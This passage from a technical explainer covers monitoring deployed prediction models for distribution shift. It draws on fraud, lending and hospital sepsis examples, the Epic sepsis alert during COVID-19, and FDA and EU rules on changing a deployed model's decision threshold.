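The heart disease results with 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, so a hospital that set up the monitor once might get a good detector or a poor one. An older method, Detectron, detected 82%, 83% and 96% of the changes in the three collections, also with 50 cases. It was more reliable on the first two, but it needs the original training data and must fit new models during monitoring. Hospitals may not be allowed to keep patient data for that purpose.

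D3M's theoretical guarantees assume that there is no concept drift, meaning that the correct answer for given inputs has not changed. The alternative models all learned from the same old data, so if fraudsters change their methods, the models may agree and all be wrong. Disagreement measures how much uncertainty about an answer remains after learning from the old data, and it can also be high when the deployed model is right.

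### Predicting the model's errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the sequential method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to settings such as credit scoring, where labels arrive too late. The adapted method trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. These predictions are often poor, so the method uses them only to flag cases where the error is probably large.

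For example, a model makes large errors on 10% of cases before launch. The second model flags 8% of all cases, made up of 7% that have large errors and 1% that do not. Some time after launch, it flags 15% of all cases. If wrongly flagged cases still make up no more than 1% of all cases, at least 14% now have large errors. The monitor raises an alarm once it has seen enough cases to rule out chance.

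The guarantee against false alarms depends on that condition. The condition would fail if a bank gained customers whom the second model rated as difficult but the first model handled well. The researchers say that it doesn't always hold exactly but that they found only small violations in realistic settings. Even when it holds, it protects only against false alarms. The second model flags the same payments at both of the banks above, so it misses the change in fraud.

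In one experiment, the researchers created 7,273 shifts in four datasets by leaving some groups out of the training data and then gradually reintroducing them. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When they averaged the second model's predictions instead, the figures were 67% and 41%. These detection rates are generous, because a shift counted as harmful only if the same test would have raised an alarm using the true errors, so shifts too small for that test to detect did not count as misses.

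In the second experiment, which used natural differences, the researchers trained models on 2014 census data from individual US states to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then tested the models on other states and on years up to 2018. Only 2% of the monitor's alarms were false, but it detected just 48% of the harmful shifts. Any rise in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter. Even so, the absence of an alarm from this monitor would be weak evidence that a model was working properly.

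### Adding a few true labels

A small number of new labels can remove the need for such assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses a second model to guess the labels of many cases, then uses the few true labels to correct the result. In its simplest form, the calculation is

estimated error = error implied by guessed labels on unlabelled cases + (true error − error implied by guessed labels) on labelled cases.

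For example, the guessed labels might imply an error rate of 12% on 1,500 unlabelled cases and 13% on 100 labelled cases, where the true rate is 18%. The estimate is then 12% + (18% − 13%) = 17%. The second model can be poor without biasing the estimate, because the labelled cases show how far off its guesses are on average. If the model is good, the estimate varies less than one based on the 100 labels alone.

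In a test on increasingly noisy images, each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which uses only labels, at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the test. In a similar test on a language model that answered questions, the error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 450 with the strongest second model and at step 509 with the weakest.

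The gain over using labels alone was therefore modest, and the tests allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many operators would find too high. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays. The comparison with the monitor that had no labels is more important. Labels can distinguish between the two banks with identical payments, and the guessed labels only speed this up. But the true labels have to come from current cases, and in many applications those labels don't exist yet.

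### Outcomes that arrive late

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a day and learns after 90 days whether each borrower is repaying. It will have made 90,000 loans before it sees the first outcome. If borrowers' behaviour changes today, tracking the model's errors cannot reveal the change for three months. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that labels are usually missing when a detector has to give a result, so many early methods that track errors cannot be used.

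The detector adds its own delay to the wait for outcomes. In an example in the previous section, a simple error monitor needed about 18,500 labelled cases to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%. The lender would need another 18 or 19 days to collect that many, so it would make about 108,500 loans under the new conditions before the alarm. If the error rate rose to 30%, the monitor would need only about 510 cases, or half a day. Nearly all the delay would then come from waiting for outcomes, so a better detector would hardly shorten it.

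Outcomes that arrive early can also mislead. A borrower may default on day 20, but the lender can't count a loan as good until day 90. If 5% of loans default within 90 days and 1% within 30 days, last month's loans will appear to have a default rate of about 1%. An operator who compared this with the usual 5% would think that borrowers had become much safer. An operator who left out all unfinished loans would overestimate the risk, because the only recent loans with known outcomes would be defaults.

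Comparing loans of the same age is better. If 2% of this month's loans default within 30 days, compared with 1% of earlier loans, the lender gets a warning two months sooner. But the early default rate is a substitute for the outcome that matters, and it works only while early and late defaults rise and fall together.

### Outcomes nobody sees

An operator never observes some outcomes because its own decisions determine which ones it can see. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If a lender approves 700 of every 1,000 applicants, it never learns whether the other 300 would have repaid. Suppose the rejected applicants' risk of default falls from 15% to 5% because the local economy has improved. The lender is now turning away good customers, but its records don't show the problem because they contain only approved loans.

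In the running example, staff usually investigate the 650 alerts and find that 160 are correct, but they don't check the other 9,350 cases. They can therefore measure the share of alerts that are correct, but not the share of fraud cases they catch. A new kind of fraud that always scores below 0.10 would leave the alerts as accurate as before, and the bank would learn of it only from customers' complaints.

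Staff can obtain some of the missing outcomes by deliberately checking cases without alerts. If they checked a random 100 each day, they would find an event only about once every two days, because only 40 of the 9,350 cases without alerts are events. They would find more by checking a larger share of the cases close to the threshold. To keep their estimate of missed events unbiased, they would then weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. An event with a one-in-ten chance of being checked would count as 10, and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance would count as 100.

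To obtain these outcomes, the lender has to lend to people it would normally refuse. If it approved three of them a day at random, it would have 270 such loans after 90 days, and the last of their outcomes would arrive 90 days after that. A default rate of 15% would then have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The lender would lose money on some of these loans in order to learn whether the threshold is still right.

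### When treatment changes the outcome

Medical treatment, like the extra help for pupils, can prevent the predicted event. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) covers models that predict what would happen under standard care. It examines whether a hospital can monitor only the patients who receive standard care, since no extra treatment has altered their outcomes.

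The answer depends on how doctors choose whom to treat. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with a score of 0.20, 200 would have the event under standard care, so the score is correct. Doctors notice signs that the records don't contain, and they treat the 500 patients who look worse. Without treatment, 30% of these patients would have had the event, compared with 10% of the others. The treatment prevents half of the events among the patients who receive it.

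The hospital then records 75 events among the treated patients and 50 among the rest, or 12.5% overall. If it monitors only the patients on standard care, it finds a rate of 10%. Both rates make the score of 0.20 look too high, although it is correct. If doctors had chosen whom to treat at random, or using only the score and the recorded inputs, the patients on standard care would have had a rate of 20%, and monitoring them alone would have worked.

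A change in doctors' habits can also look like drift. If they begin to treat 800 of these patients instead of 500, those left on standard care will probably be healthier still, and the recorded rate will fall further without any change in the patients' condition or the model. If doctors treat every patient above the threshold, no patients on standard care remain there to monitor. Feng and colleagues find that their monitoring procedure works only if patients of each kind still have some chance of receiving standard care.

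### Dividing a loss among its causes

Once outcomes show that performance has fallen, the operator can ask how much of the fall each change explains. The following figures show how the daily cost of the fraud system might rise from 850 to 2,150.

| | Domestic payments | Cost of each | Overseas payments | Cost of each | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 9,000 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 850 |
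| This year | 7,000 | 0.05 | 3,000 | 0.60 | 2,150 |

The mix of payments has changed, and so has the average cost of the decision on an overseas payment. To separate the two effects, the operator can first apply the new mix to last year's costs, which raises the total to 1,550. The mix then accounts for 700 of the increase, and the higher cost per overseas payment accounts for the other 600. If the operator changes the cost per payment first instead, the higher cost accounts for only 200 and the mix for 1,100.

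The answer depends on the order in which the two changes are considered, because the extra overseas payments add more to the total cost when each one costs more. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over all possible orders and assigns 900 of the increase to the mix and 400 to the cost per payment. This division is consistent and adds up to the total, but it does not predict what a repair would save. If the bank brought the cost of each overseas payment back to 0.40, it would save 600 a day, not 400.

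Different causes need different repairs. If the mix alone had changed, every type of decision could be as good as before, and a new threshold might save nothing. But a higher cost per overseas payment suggests that the scores or the threshold no longer suit those payments. Like the division by Liu and colleagues, this calculation needs outcomes from the new period, so it can explain a loss only after it has occurred.

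The categories are also statistical, so they don't identify what caused a change. The cost of overseas payments may have risen because thieves found a new method or because a supplier's location data became faulty. The first cause would require a new model, while the second would require contacting the supplier.

### The system around the model

Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, argue that monitoring should therefore include information about the system around the model. In their example, a website uses a model to predict which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and a drift detector raises an alarm. At least three explanations are possible:

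| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A marketing campaign for older shoppers has changed the mix of visitors for a while | Campaign calendar | Wait |
| A competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave | Market news | Retrain the model |
| A changed data format and out-of-date features have corrupted the inputs | Error logs and time stamps | Repair the data feed |

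The alarm is the same in all three cases. Retraining the model after every alarm would be right in the second case, but in the third it would fit the model to faulty data.

Leest and colleagues reviewed 94 research papers and concluded that most monitoring methods use only a model's inputs, predictions and outcomes. They call everything else that could help explain a change "context". Engineers do use context in practice, for example in a rule that raises an alarm if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. But they often record their reasons only in chat messages or personal notes, where colleagues can't find them. Recording the reasons properly would help others set sensible limits, avoid repeated false alarms and trace faults.

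Context can also help an operator choose between the assumptions in the two-worlds argument, although it can't show how many decisions are wrong. Covariate shift is a reasonable first guess if overseas payments double in the week of a holiday, but not if they double just after another bank publicly reports a wave of overseas fraud. The operator should still treat the guess as provisional, because a campaign and a data fault can happen in the same week, and finding one plausible explanation may lead the operator to miss the other.

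The survey's research questions are about how papers describe and use context, so it does not show whether teams that use context have fewer false alarms or find faults sooner. Collecting context also takes work, since someone has to keep the calendars, logs and lists of dependencies up to date.

### Are operational signals enough?

Simple operational signals might warn hospitals and banks in time, making these estimates unnecessary. The best evidence for this view is Kopanitsa's study of four clinical systems, in which missing inputs and late data were associated with worsening calibration. Such signals are easy to collect, don't require outcomes, and often indicate where the fault is. An operator who can run only one kind of monitoring might reasonably start with them.

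However, operational signals can detect only problems that affect the flow of data. When the fraudsters switched to low-scoring payments, every field was complete and every record arrived on time. The two banks would have had identical system logs as well as identical payments. Operational signals can also raise needless alarms, since a late input with little weight in the model may not change any decisions.

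*A Perspective on a Quality Management System for AI/ML-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Bartels, Dudink and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at the University Medical Center Utrecht that uses premature babies' vital signs to predict whether they are asleep, so that nurses can avoid disturbing them. After launch, nobody regularly records whether the babies are actually asleep. The hospital's dashboard instead tracks the share of valid requests to the model and how often it predicts each state. These measures don't show whether the predictions are correct.

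If a monitor came loose and stopped sending data, the share of valid requests would fall. If new equipment made the model report every baby as awake, the share of babies reported awake would rise visibly. But if the model misclassified some sleeping babies as awake and an equal number of waking babies as asleep, both shares would stay the same. To find that error, someone would have to watch the babies. Trained students did this when the hospital first validated the model, and a few days of observation each year would provide the labels that the dashboard lacks.

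## Why detecting drift does not change the decisions

Suppose students in Utrecht watched the babies again and found that the sleep model now mistook many sleeping babies for waking ones. The next morning the model would make the same mistakes, because finding an error does not correct it. The same is true of any system with a fixed rule:

1. The system acts on a case if the score s(x) is at or above the threshold t.
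2. A monitor produces an alarm, a chart or a report, but the system doesn't use any of these to calculate s(x) or to set t.
3. The system therefore makes the same decision on a given case whether or not the monitor has raised an alarm.

The decisions change only if a person or a program responds to a drift alarm by changing the model, the threshold, the inputs or what happens after an alert.

Staff often make allowances for a faulty system, but they can correct only the decisions they see. A nurse who has heard that the infection alert is unreliable may examine the patient before calling a doctor. But if a patient's score is wrongly below the threshold, she gets no alert to question. When a system blocks payments automatically, no one checks its decisions before they take effect.

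### Open and closed loops

A drift monitor that only reports to a dashboard does not change a system's decisions, just as a thermometer placed next to a heater on a timer does not change how long the heater runs, however accurate the thermometer is. Control engineers call the timed heater an open loop because it runs for an hour however warm the room is. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and switching the heater on or off.

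*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for computer models of machines and other physical systems. In a "digital shadow", data flow automatically from the machine to the model but not back. In a "digital twin", the model's results also affect how the machine runs. The paper cites an earlier review in which fewer than 10% of studies on digital twins demonstrated this return path. The figure is a share of published studies, not working systems, so it doesn't show how many banks or hospitals have a similar return path.

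After an alarm, an operator needs four things to close the loop:

1. **A diagnosis.** Someone has to find out whether the cause is, for example, a new type of fraud or a broken data feed.
2. **A chosen response.** The operator can wait, repair the feed, move the threshold, retrain the model or switch it off.
3. **A tested replacement.** A new threshold or model needs evidence that it will do better than the old one.
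4. **Someone authorised to release it.** The engineer who sees the alarm may not be allowed to change how the bank treats its customers.

Some monitors do trigger a change by themselves. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues about a customer-service chatbot that suppresses a suggested reply if the model isn't confident enough, or if the reply mentions a time, because the model might invent the shop's opening hours. The program can act at once because the engineers settled the diagnosis, the response, the test and the permission in advance, which is possible only for faults that someone has foreseen.

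An automatic fallback also adds costs when the alarm is false. If the alert system in the running example fell back to raising no alerts, an ordinary day would cost 1,800 instead of 850. A monitor that triggered the fallback by mistake on one day in 50 would add an average of 19 a day. But a fault that made the system alert on every case would cost 9,800 a day, so the fallback would save 8,000 on each such day. It would break even if it prevented one such day every 14 months.

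### How much of the delay comes after detection

After the fraudsters switched to payments with a score of 0.05, the bank wrongly let 500 payments a day through without a check. On average, each of these decisions lost the bank as much as one false alert. If the bank discovers the change from customers' complaints after 10 days, and then needs another 50 days to diagnose the problem, approve a new model and release it, it will have made 30,000 wrong decisions. It will have made 25,000 of them after it knew something was wrong.

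| | Days to detect | Days from detection to change | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original timetable | 10 | 50 | 30,000 |
| Detection takes half as long | 5 | 50 | 27,500 |
| The response takes half as long | 10 | 25 | 17,500 |
| Staff start checking these payments by hand after two days | 10 | 2 | 6,000 |

If a change causes the same loss every day, detection takes D days and the response takes a further R days, then the share of the loss that comes after detection is R / (D + R). Here that share is 50 / 60, or five sixths. Halving the detection time would remove about 8% of the total loss, while halving the response time would remove about 42%.

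If the daily loss starts at zero and grows steadily, a slow response adds even more to the total loss, because the later days have larger losses. Only about 3% of the total then occurs before detection. Halving the detection time would reduce the total by 16%, because the repair would also happen earlier, but halving the response time would reduce it by 66%.

These times are invented, and the balance differs between systems. The lender in the previous section needs about 108 days for detection, most of them spent waiting for outcomes. If it then took 50 days to respond, halving the detection time would remove about a third of the loss. If a monitor triggers a fallback immediately, almost all of the loss comes before detection, so faster detection prevents a larger share of the loss once the operator has shortened the response. Even in an emergency, the response can take longer than detection.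 Cloudflare's automated test found its fault within minutes, but engineers took nearly three more hours to stop the bad files.

### What engineers do with alarms

Many teams have someone whose job is to respond to alarms. Several of the engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues described a rota in which one person looks after a model for a week or two, opens a ticket for each fault and writes a report at the end. But one engineer said they typically ignored most alerts, estimated that about 90% needed no immediate action, and could recall only one critical alert in years. This is one person's recollection, and the researchers did not count alarms.

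Detecting drift does not change the decisions partly because there are too many false alarms. Teams often set an alarm on every input and every prediction, and new staff dread their first weeks on call because they don't know which alarms matter. One engineer said the difficulty was choosing the limits that trigger the alarms, rather than building the alarms, because "no one knows how to set those predicate values". When the person who chose the limits leaves, colleagues struggle to interpret them.

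One company trained another model to decide which alarms to show, based on how often engineers had acted on earlier alarms of the same type. This could save a lot of work, but if the engineers had been wrong to ignore a type of alarm, the model would learn to hide it.

When engineers do act, they often choose the quickest repair. One team's model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings. Correcting the model would have meant relabelling the training data, so an engineer added a rule to look for similar spellings. Other teams kept an older or simpler model as a fallback. These repairs change decisions quickly, but the added rules accumulate, and one engineer considered them too risky to remove even after the model had improved. The added rules are also fixed, so they can go out of date too.

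Replacing a model takes longer, partly because people want to check the new one first. Engineers reviewed the results themselves before each stage of a release. At one company, the product team also had to approve every change, after seeing evidence that it would lead significantly more people to subscribe. Many teams kept a shared list of faults, which often contained more than they could deal with promptly.

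Some teams retrain on a schedule instead of waiting for alarms, at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months. One team chose daily retraining so that no decline would last longer than a day. None of the engineers described a scientific way of choosing the interval, and one called it "finger to the wind". Scheduled retraining can change decisions without an alarm, but it needs recent labels, and one engineer's labels always arrived at least two weeks late. Retraining also doesn't change the decision threshold unless someone refits it.

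### The sepsis alert during COVID-19

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert used a model from Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record systems. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, a model score of 6 triggered the alert at the hospital, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

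*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The study used a threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives daily figures for the 24 hospitals combined, with weeks numbered from each health system's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
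|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

A manager who watched only the number of alerts would have noticed nothing in the first two weeks, because the hospitals were also emptying. The share of patients with an alert was already rising, but this could have been harmless, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and relatively healthy patients were staying away. Losing those patients can raise the share but not the total number of alerts. When the total rose by 43%, the hospitals must have had more patients with high scores than before.

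At Michigan, nurses noticed the problem and reported it. A committee with authority over clinical AI then stopped the alerts, between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The committee chose to do without the alerts, so it didn't need a tested replacement.

The cause of the extra alerts is less certain than the decision. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and attribute them to distribution shift. They argue that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. Wong, Cao and colleagues are more cautious, although Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee, co-wrote both papers. Wong's team did not test the model's accuracy, and they point out that even correct alerts can be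 disruptive when staff are overstretched.

Suppose that in the running example, alerts double from 650 to 1,300 a day, but events stay at 200 and the system still catches 160 of them. False alerts then rise to 1,140, and the daily cost is 1,140 + 40 × 9 = 1,500, which is still less than the 1,800 with the system off. But if staff are so busy that each false alert costs twice as much as before, the daily cost rises to 2,640, and switching the system off is better. The committee could therefore have been right to switch it off even if the relation between symptoms and sepsis had not changed. Raising the threshold might have been better, but only if the scores still ranked patients well.

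Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals decide in advance who should look for each kind of change and what to do about it. The table gives some of their examples.

| Change | Who should notice it | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| New testing or measuring equipment | The committee tracks equipment, and clinicians report new procedures | Check the model's output, then retrain or adjust it if necessary |
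| New diagnosis codes | The IT department tells the committee | Retrain the model if staff can't convert the codes directly |
| A disease becomes more or less common | The committee monitors calibration, and clinicians report scores that seem too high or too low | Recalibrate, and retrain if necessary |
| Seasonal illness | The committee looks for seasonal patterns in performance | Retrain, or use different models at different times of year |
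| A new disease or another unexpected event | Clinicians report problems directly to the committee | Switch the model off for a while or retrain it, depending on the cause |

The checklist covers diagnosis, response and who is responsible. It is expert advice, and the letter gives no evidence that hospitals using it correct their models sooner.

### The same alert in recent years

Hospitals kept using the first version of the sepsis model after the pandemic's first wave. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined nearly 146,000 visits to two US emergency departments in 2023. Both departments still used the recommended threshold of 6. Within a six-hour window, the alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of the alerts were correct. Half of the alerts came at or after the onset of sepsis. Without earlier results from the same departments, we can't tell whether the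 model had degraded or had always worked badly there.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site. But in August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version, while 95 had changed to the new one.

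Neglect is at most part of the explanation. Hospitals did not have the results of this comparison until February 2026. All four health systems had also adjusted the new model to their own patients before using it, which takes data and staff. Thresholds didn't transfer well either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, Oregon Health & Science University 29, MetroHealth in Cleveland 35 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. Each hospital therefore had to test the new model itself, even though it was already available.

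The new version still raises many false alerts. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Replacing an old model reduces unhelpful alerts, but staff still need a way to deal with the rest.

### When it is right to leave the rule alone

An operator who does nothing after an alarm may be making the right choice. Suppose one alarm in ten reflects a change that matters. When it does, a new threshold saves 500 a day. When it doesn't, the new threshold makes sound decisions worse and costs 100 a day. Changing the threshold after every alarm would then have an average result of

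0.1 × 500 − 0.9 × 100 = −40 a day.

The operator would do better to ignore all the alarms than to act on all of them. At these costs, changing the threshold is worthwhile only if the alarm has more than a one-in-six chance of mattering. If a day spent checking logs and a few new labels raises that chance from 10% to 50%, the expected gain from the same change is 200 a day. It is therefore often sensible to respond to a weak alarm by gathering more evidence before changing the threshold.

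The calculation doesn't justify ignoring alarms. An engineer who investigates an alarm but keeps the old threshold leaves the system unchanged, just as ignoring the alarm would. But if the next alarm involves the same group of payments, the engineer can compare it with the earlier findings instead of starting again.

### Proposals for linking alarms to actions

Several recent papers argue that monitoring should be part of a system that controls what a model may do. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) considers AI agents that place orders or allocate medical resources with little supervision. It proposes giving these agents more freedom only if each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a control action chosen in advance and a named person who takes over when necessary.

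A bank could prepare in this way for a fall in the base rate to 0.5%, which required a threshold of 0.31 in the running example. It might decide in advance that if the share of correct alerts drops below 10% for a week, the head of fraud operations will switch to that threshold the same day. The bank would already have tested the threshold on old data from a quiet season.

This would save weeks, but partly by skipping the diagnosis. If a broken data feed had made the scores worse, the share of correct alerts would also fall, and raising the threshold would make the system miss even more fraud. It would be safer to have someone check the feed first, but the bank has to decide how much delay that check is worth.

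*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) distinguishes monitoring, which reports how a system behaves, from assurance, which determines whether it may continue to operate, with restrictions if necessary. The proposed framework scores each system's readiness for use and checks whether a small change in the threshold would change the verdict. It also defines stages of intervention and allows a system to return to normal use after repairs and a new assessment.

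Alsayed works for a company that specialises in AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the idea. The paper's abstract describes an evaluation on facial recognition systems and a discussion of healthcare, but the paper lists experiments in both fields among its contributions. The evaluation covers systems that look acceptable on single measures but turn out to be unstable. It does not show whether an organisation with this framework would correct wrong decisions any sooner. Finding that out would require following organisations over time.

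Morgan (2026) proposes a "control stack" whose top layer can call in a person or restore an earlier version when a measure passes a limit. In the bottom layer, which is the most practical part, the organisation stores each model version together with its data, settings and policies, so that it can restore all of them at once. Morgan states that the work does not evaluate any deployed system, and Dai and colleagues describe their article as conceptual.

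These proposals therefore rest on the argument that an alarm with no assigned response does nothing. That argument is sound, but it isn't evidence that a particular arrangement of scores, stages and committees is worth the effort. A more elaborate procedure could lengthen the 50 days between detection and release. A useful trial would record when each harmful change began, when someone detected it and when the decisions changed, both with and without the new procedure.

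### Who may change the rule

In a hospital, the person who notices a problem often lacks the authority to decide what to do about it. Bartels and colleagues describe how Utrecht divides these roles for its sleep model. Data scientists in the Digital Health department watch the dashboard and can recalibrate the model, but the neonatal unit, as the user, must decide whether to stop using it or have it recalibrated and retested. The responsible doctor approves the model for use after consulting a data scientist. This division keeps medical decisions with medical staff, but it works only if the data scientists know whom to tell and the unit responds.

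Outside companies supply many medical models, and regulators may have to approve changes to them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes in advance under a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

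For example, a company might ask for permission to set an alert threshold anywhere between 0.08 and 0.15, provided that each new value catches at least 80% of events in recent data from the hospital concerned. If the base rate rose slightly, the company could lower the threshold to 0.09 as soon as that value passed the test. If the right threshold turned out to be 0.025, as it did when the base rate reached 8%, the plan would not cover the change. A plan shortens the wait for approval only when the company expected the kind and size of change needed.

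Other countries may adopt similar arrangements. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has published its own guidance on these plans for software, to make national rules more alike.

Some medical software falls outside the FDA's device rules. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the agency no longer discusses how automated the software is or how urgent the decision is as factors in whether the software merely offers a recommendation. This widens the range of software doctors can use that doesn't count as a device. For such software, the hospital and its supplier have to agree between themselves who may change a threshold.

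The FDA is also considering how to regulate devices built on generative AI. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which is neither guidance nor policy, with comments due by 19 October (FDA, 2026). One idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would protect patients only if someone acted promptly on what the monitoring found. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers may need to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product, since another company may change that model.

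The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after release. It also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects either the system's compliance with the Act or its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial, which resembles the FDA's approach. Whether a new threshold counts as substantial depends on how much it changes the system's behaviour and whether the provider planned for it.

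These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act's credit-scoring category excludes fraud detection, so the bank in the running example could probably change its fraud threshold without having to meet these duties.

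The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that, as Morgan describes it, combines monitoring with responding to incidents and continually improving the system. But a voluntary framework doesn't give anyone in a particular bank or hospital the authority to respond.

### The case for a locked model

Many developers lock a model before release so that it doesn't learn from new cases, and they have good reasons. Tests before release apply to one version, and their results may no longer hold if the model or the threshold changes. A hospital with 50 events a year that changed its rule every month would have only about four events to judge each version by. Frequent changes would also make it harder for doctors to learn what a given score means and for investigators to reconstruct why the system missed a patient.

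Locking a model also prevents some errors that retraining can introduce, such as learning from a faulty data feed or lowering risk estimates because patients were treated successfully. Bartels and colleagues locked the sleep model partly because it uses only vital signs, which they thought made a serious decline in performance unlikely. New monitoring equipment or a different group of babies could still cause one.

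Locking a model does not preserve the conditions in which it was tested. Kopanitsa's four clinical systems kept their models and thresholds, yet their calibration declined within two years. If the base rate has quadrupled, the old test results no longer show how many alerts will be right or how much harm the errors will do. Keeping the rule because it was validated then makes little sense, since the conditions it was validated under no longer hold.

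A hospital also has options between locking a model permanently and letting it change by itself. It can keep the model locked and move only the threshold, which is easier to test and to reverse. It can also set a date for the next review. At Utrecht, the formal approval of the sleep model must be renewed at set intervals and after events such as an incident, a power failure or an update to supporting software. The responsible doctor then has to decide whether the model is still fit for use, even if no monitor has raised an alarm.

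## Methods that update the rule, and how they fail

An operator can respond to a wrong decision rule in at least five ways. The table lists them roughly in order of how much each one changes, from moving the threshold to ending automatic decisions.

| Response | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | A change in costs, staff capacity or the base rate | Scores that rank cases wrongly |
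| Recalibrate the scores | Scores that are too high, too low or too spread out | Scores that rank cases wrongly |
| Retrain the model | A new relation between inputs and outcome | Faulty inputs or outcomes |
| Roll back to an earlier version | A bad release of a model, a feature or other software | A change in the world |
| Stop automatic decisions and refer cases to people | A serious fault that nobody can yet explain | A workload beyond what staff can check |

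The table omits repairing a data feed because that doesn't change the rule. But if the feed caused the problem, the operator should repair it before trying anything else.

### Retraining on faulty data

The hospital model's score has log-odds of −3 + x1 + x2. In this example, x2 is 1.5 for half of the patients and −1.5 for the rest, and a laboratory system starts attaching x2 to the wrong patients. The recorded x2 values then carry no information about risk, so a model retrained on these records gives x2 no weight. For patients with x1 = 0, it averages the 18% risk of one half with the 1% risk of the other and gives all of them a score of 0.097, just too low for an alert.

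The retrained model predicts better than the old one on the scrambled records, so a routine comparison would favour it, but it causes harm once the laboratory fixes its system. The old model would immediately have scored the high-risk half at 0.18 again and raised alerts, whereas the retrained model still scores them at 0.097 and misses them until someone retrains it again.

Updating a model on wrongly recorded outcomes can make its decisions worse. If a software fault deletes half of a bank's fraud reports, the deployed model's decisions don't change, because it doesn't use the reports as inputs. But payments with a 15% risk of fraud now appear in the records to have a 7.5% risk. If the alert threshold lies between these two figures, a model retrained or recalibrated on the records will stop raising alerts on those payments.

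### Estimating a new base rate without labels

The odds correction for label shift requires the new base rate, which the operator may not know for months. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate that rate from the model's own decisions. Its example is a hypothetical pneumonia detector that flags about 0.1% of patients for several months and then 5% in January. The true rate in January could differ from 5%, because the detector misses some ill patients and flags some healthy ones.

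Their method, black-box shift estimation, uses the fact that label shift leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged. In the running example these are 80% and 95%. If the new base rate is π′, the expected share of cases with an alert is

0.80 × π′ + 0.05 × (1 − π′).

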